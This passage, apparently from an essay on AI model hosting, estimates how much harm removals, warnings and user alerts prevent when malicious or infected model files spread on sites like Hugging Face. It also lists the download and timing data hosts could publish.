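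Warnings can work nearly as well as removal if people can't overlook them. Browsers that recognise a phishing page cover it with a full-screen warning. Oest and colleagues estimated that attacks were about 72% as effective as before an hour after detection, 44% after two hours, and below 10% after seven. Hugging Face's labels are much easier to miss. The closest equivalent would be for the downloading software to stop and ask the user to confirm. This would help only with infected files, because the user of a nudification tool already knows what it does.

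Of these measures, only alerts help people who already have the file. In the phishing study, thieves made their first fraudulent transaction an average of 5.19 days after the victim's visit. The company therefore often had time to secure the accounts, and the researchers reported tens of thousands of visits to help it do so. Similarly, someone whose computer has run password-stealing malware could change their passwords before a thief uses them if a warning arrives within a day or two.

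When an infected file spreads quickly, alerting the people who downloaded it can protect more people than removing it. If the download rate halves every 12 hours, removing the file after 48 hours prevents only 6% of downloads, because the other 94% have already happened. If an alert reaches 60% of the people who have the file and half of those it reaches act in time, it protects about 28% of everyone who would have downloaded the file, more than four times as many as removal does.

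Hugging Face may be able to send such alerts to some users. Its public download counter doesn't identify anyone, but Longpre and colleagues used internal records that could link repeated downloads by the same user. Several of them work at Hugging Face. They don't say whether the records include a way to contact users. People who download without logging in would still depend on public warnings.

### What hosts would need to publish

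These results depend mostly on numbers that nobody has measured for malicious models. If a model is removed after 48 hours, changing the half-life of downloads from 12 hours to 30 days increases the share of downloads prevented about fifteenfold. If half of the blocked users then find another copy, that share is halved. For services, relaunch time matters as much as response time. A host's average response time therefore doesn't measure how much harm its removals prevent.

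The assumption of steady halving is also too simple. Downloads of GPT-OSS 120B did not fade in its first six months, and downloads of a model that reaches a trending list may rise for days before they fall. With a real download history, one could skip the formula and add up the downloads before each possible removal time.

Hugging Face already has much of the necessary data. Longpre and colleagues released weekly download figures for 851,000 models, covering June 2020 to August 2025. But weekly totals are too coarse to compare removal after two hours with removal after two days. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Because they started from the models available on the site, the ones Hugging Face had removed are presumably missing.

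For each removed model, a host could publish the times of upload, first report and removal, and the number of downloads each hour, excluding repeats by the same user. It could replace the model's name with a number so that the list doesn't help people find copies. The downloads before removal would show how quickly demand was growing or fading. They can't show how many more there would have been if the model had stayed up, but downloads of similar models that the host found late would give some idea.

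The host could estimate s from the copies it still stores. If a removed LoRA had 100 downloads a day, and downloads of its known copies rise from 10 a day to 40 after the removal, about 30 of the 100 blocked users have found a copy on the same site, so s is at least 30%. Counting those who went elsewhere would require figures from other hosts. To track relaunches, the host would need to record when a removed file or a banned uploader reappears.
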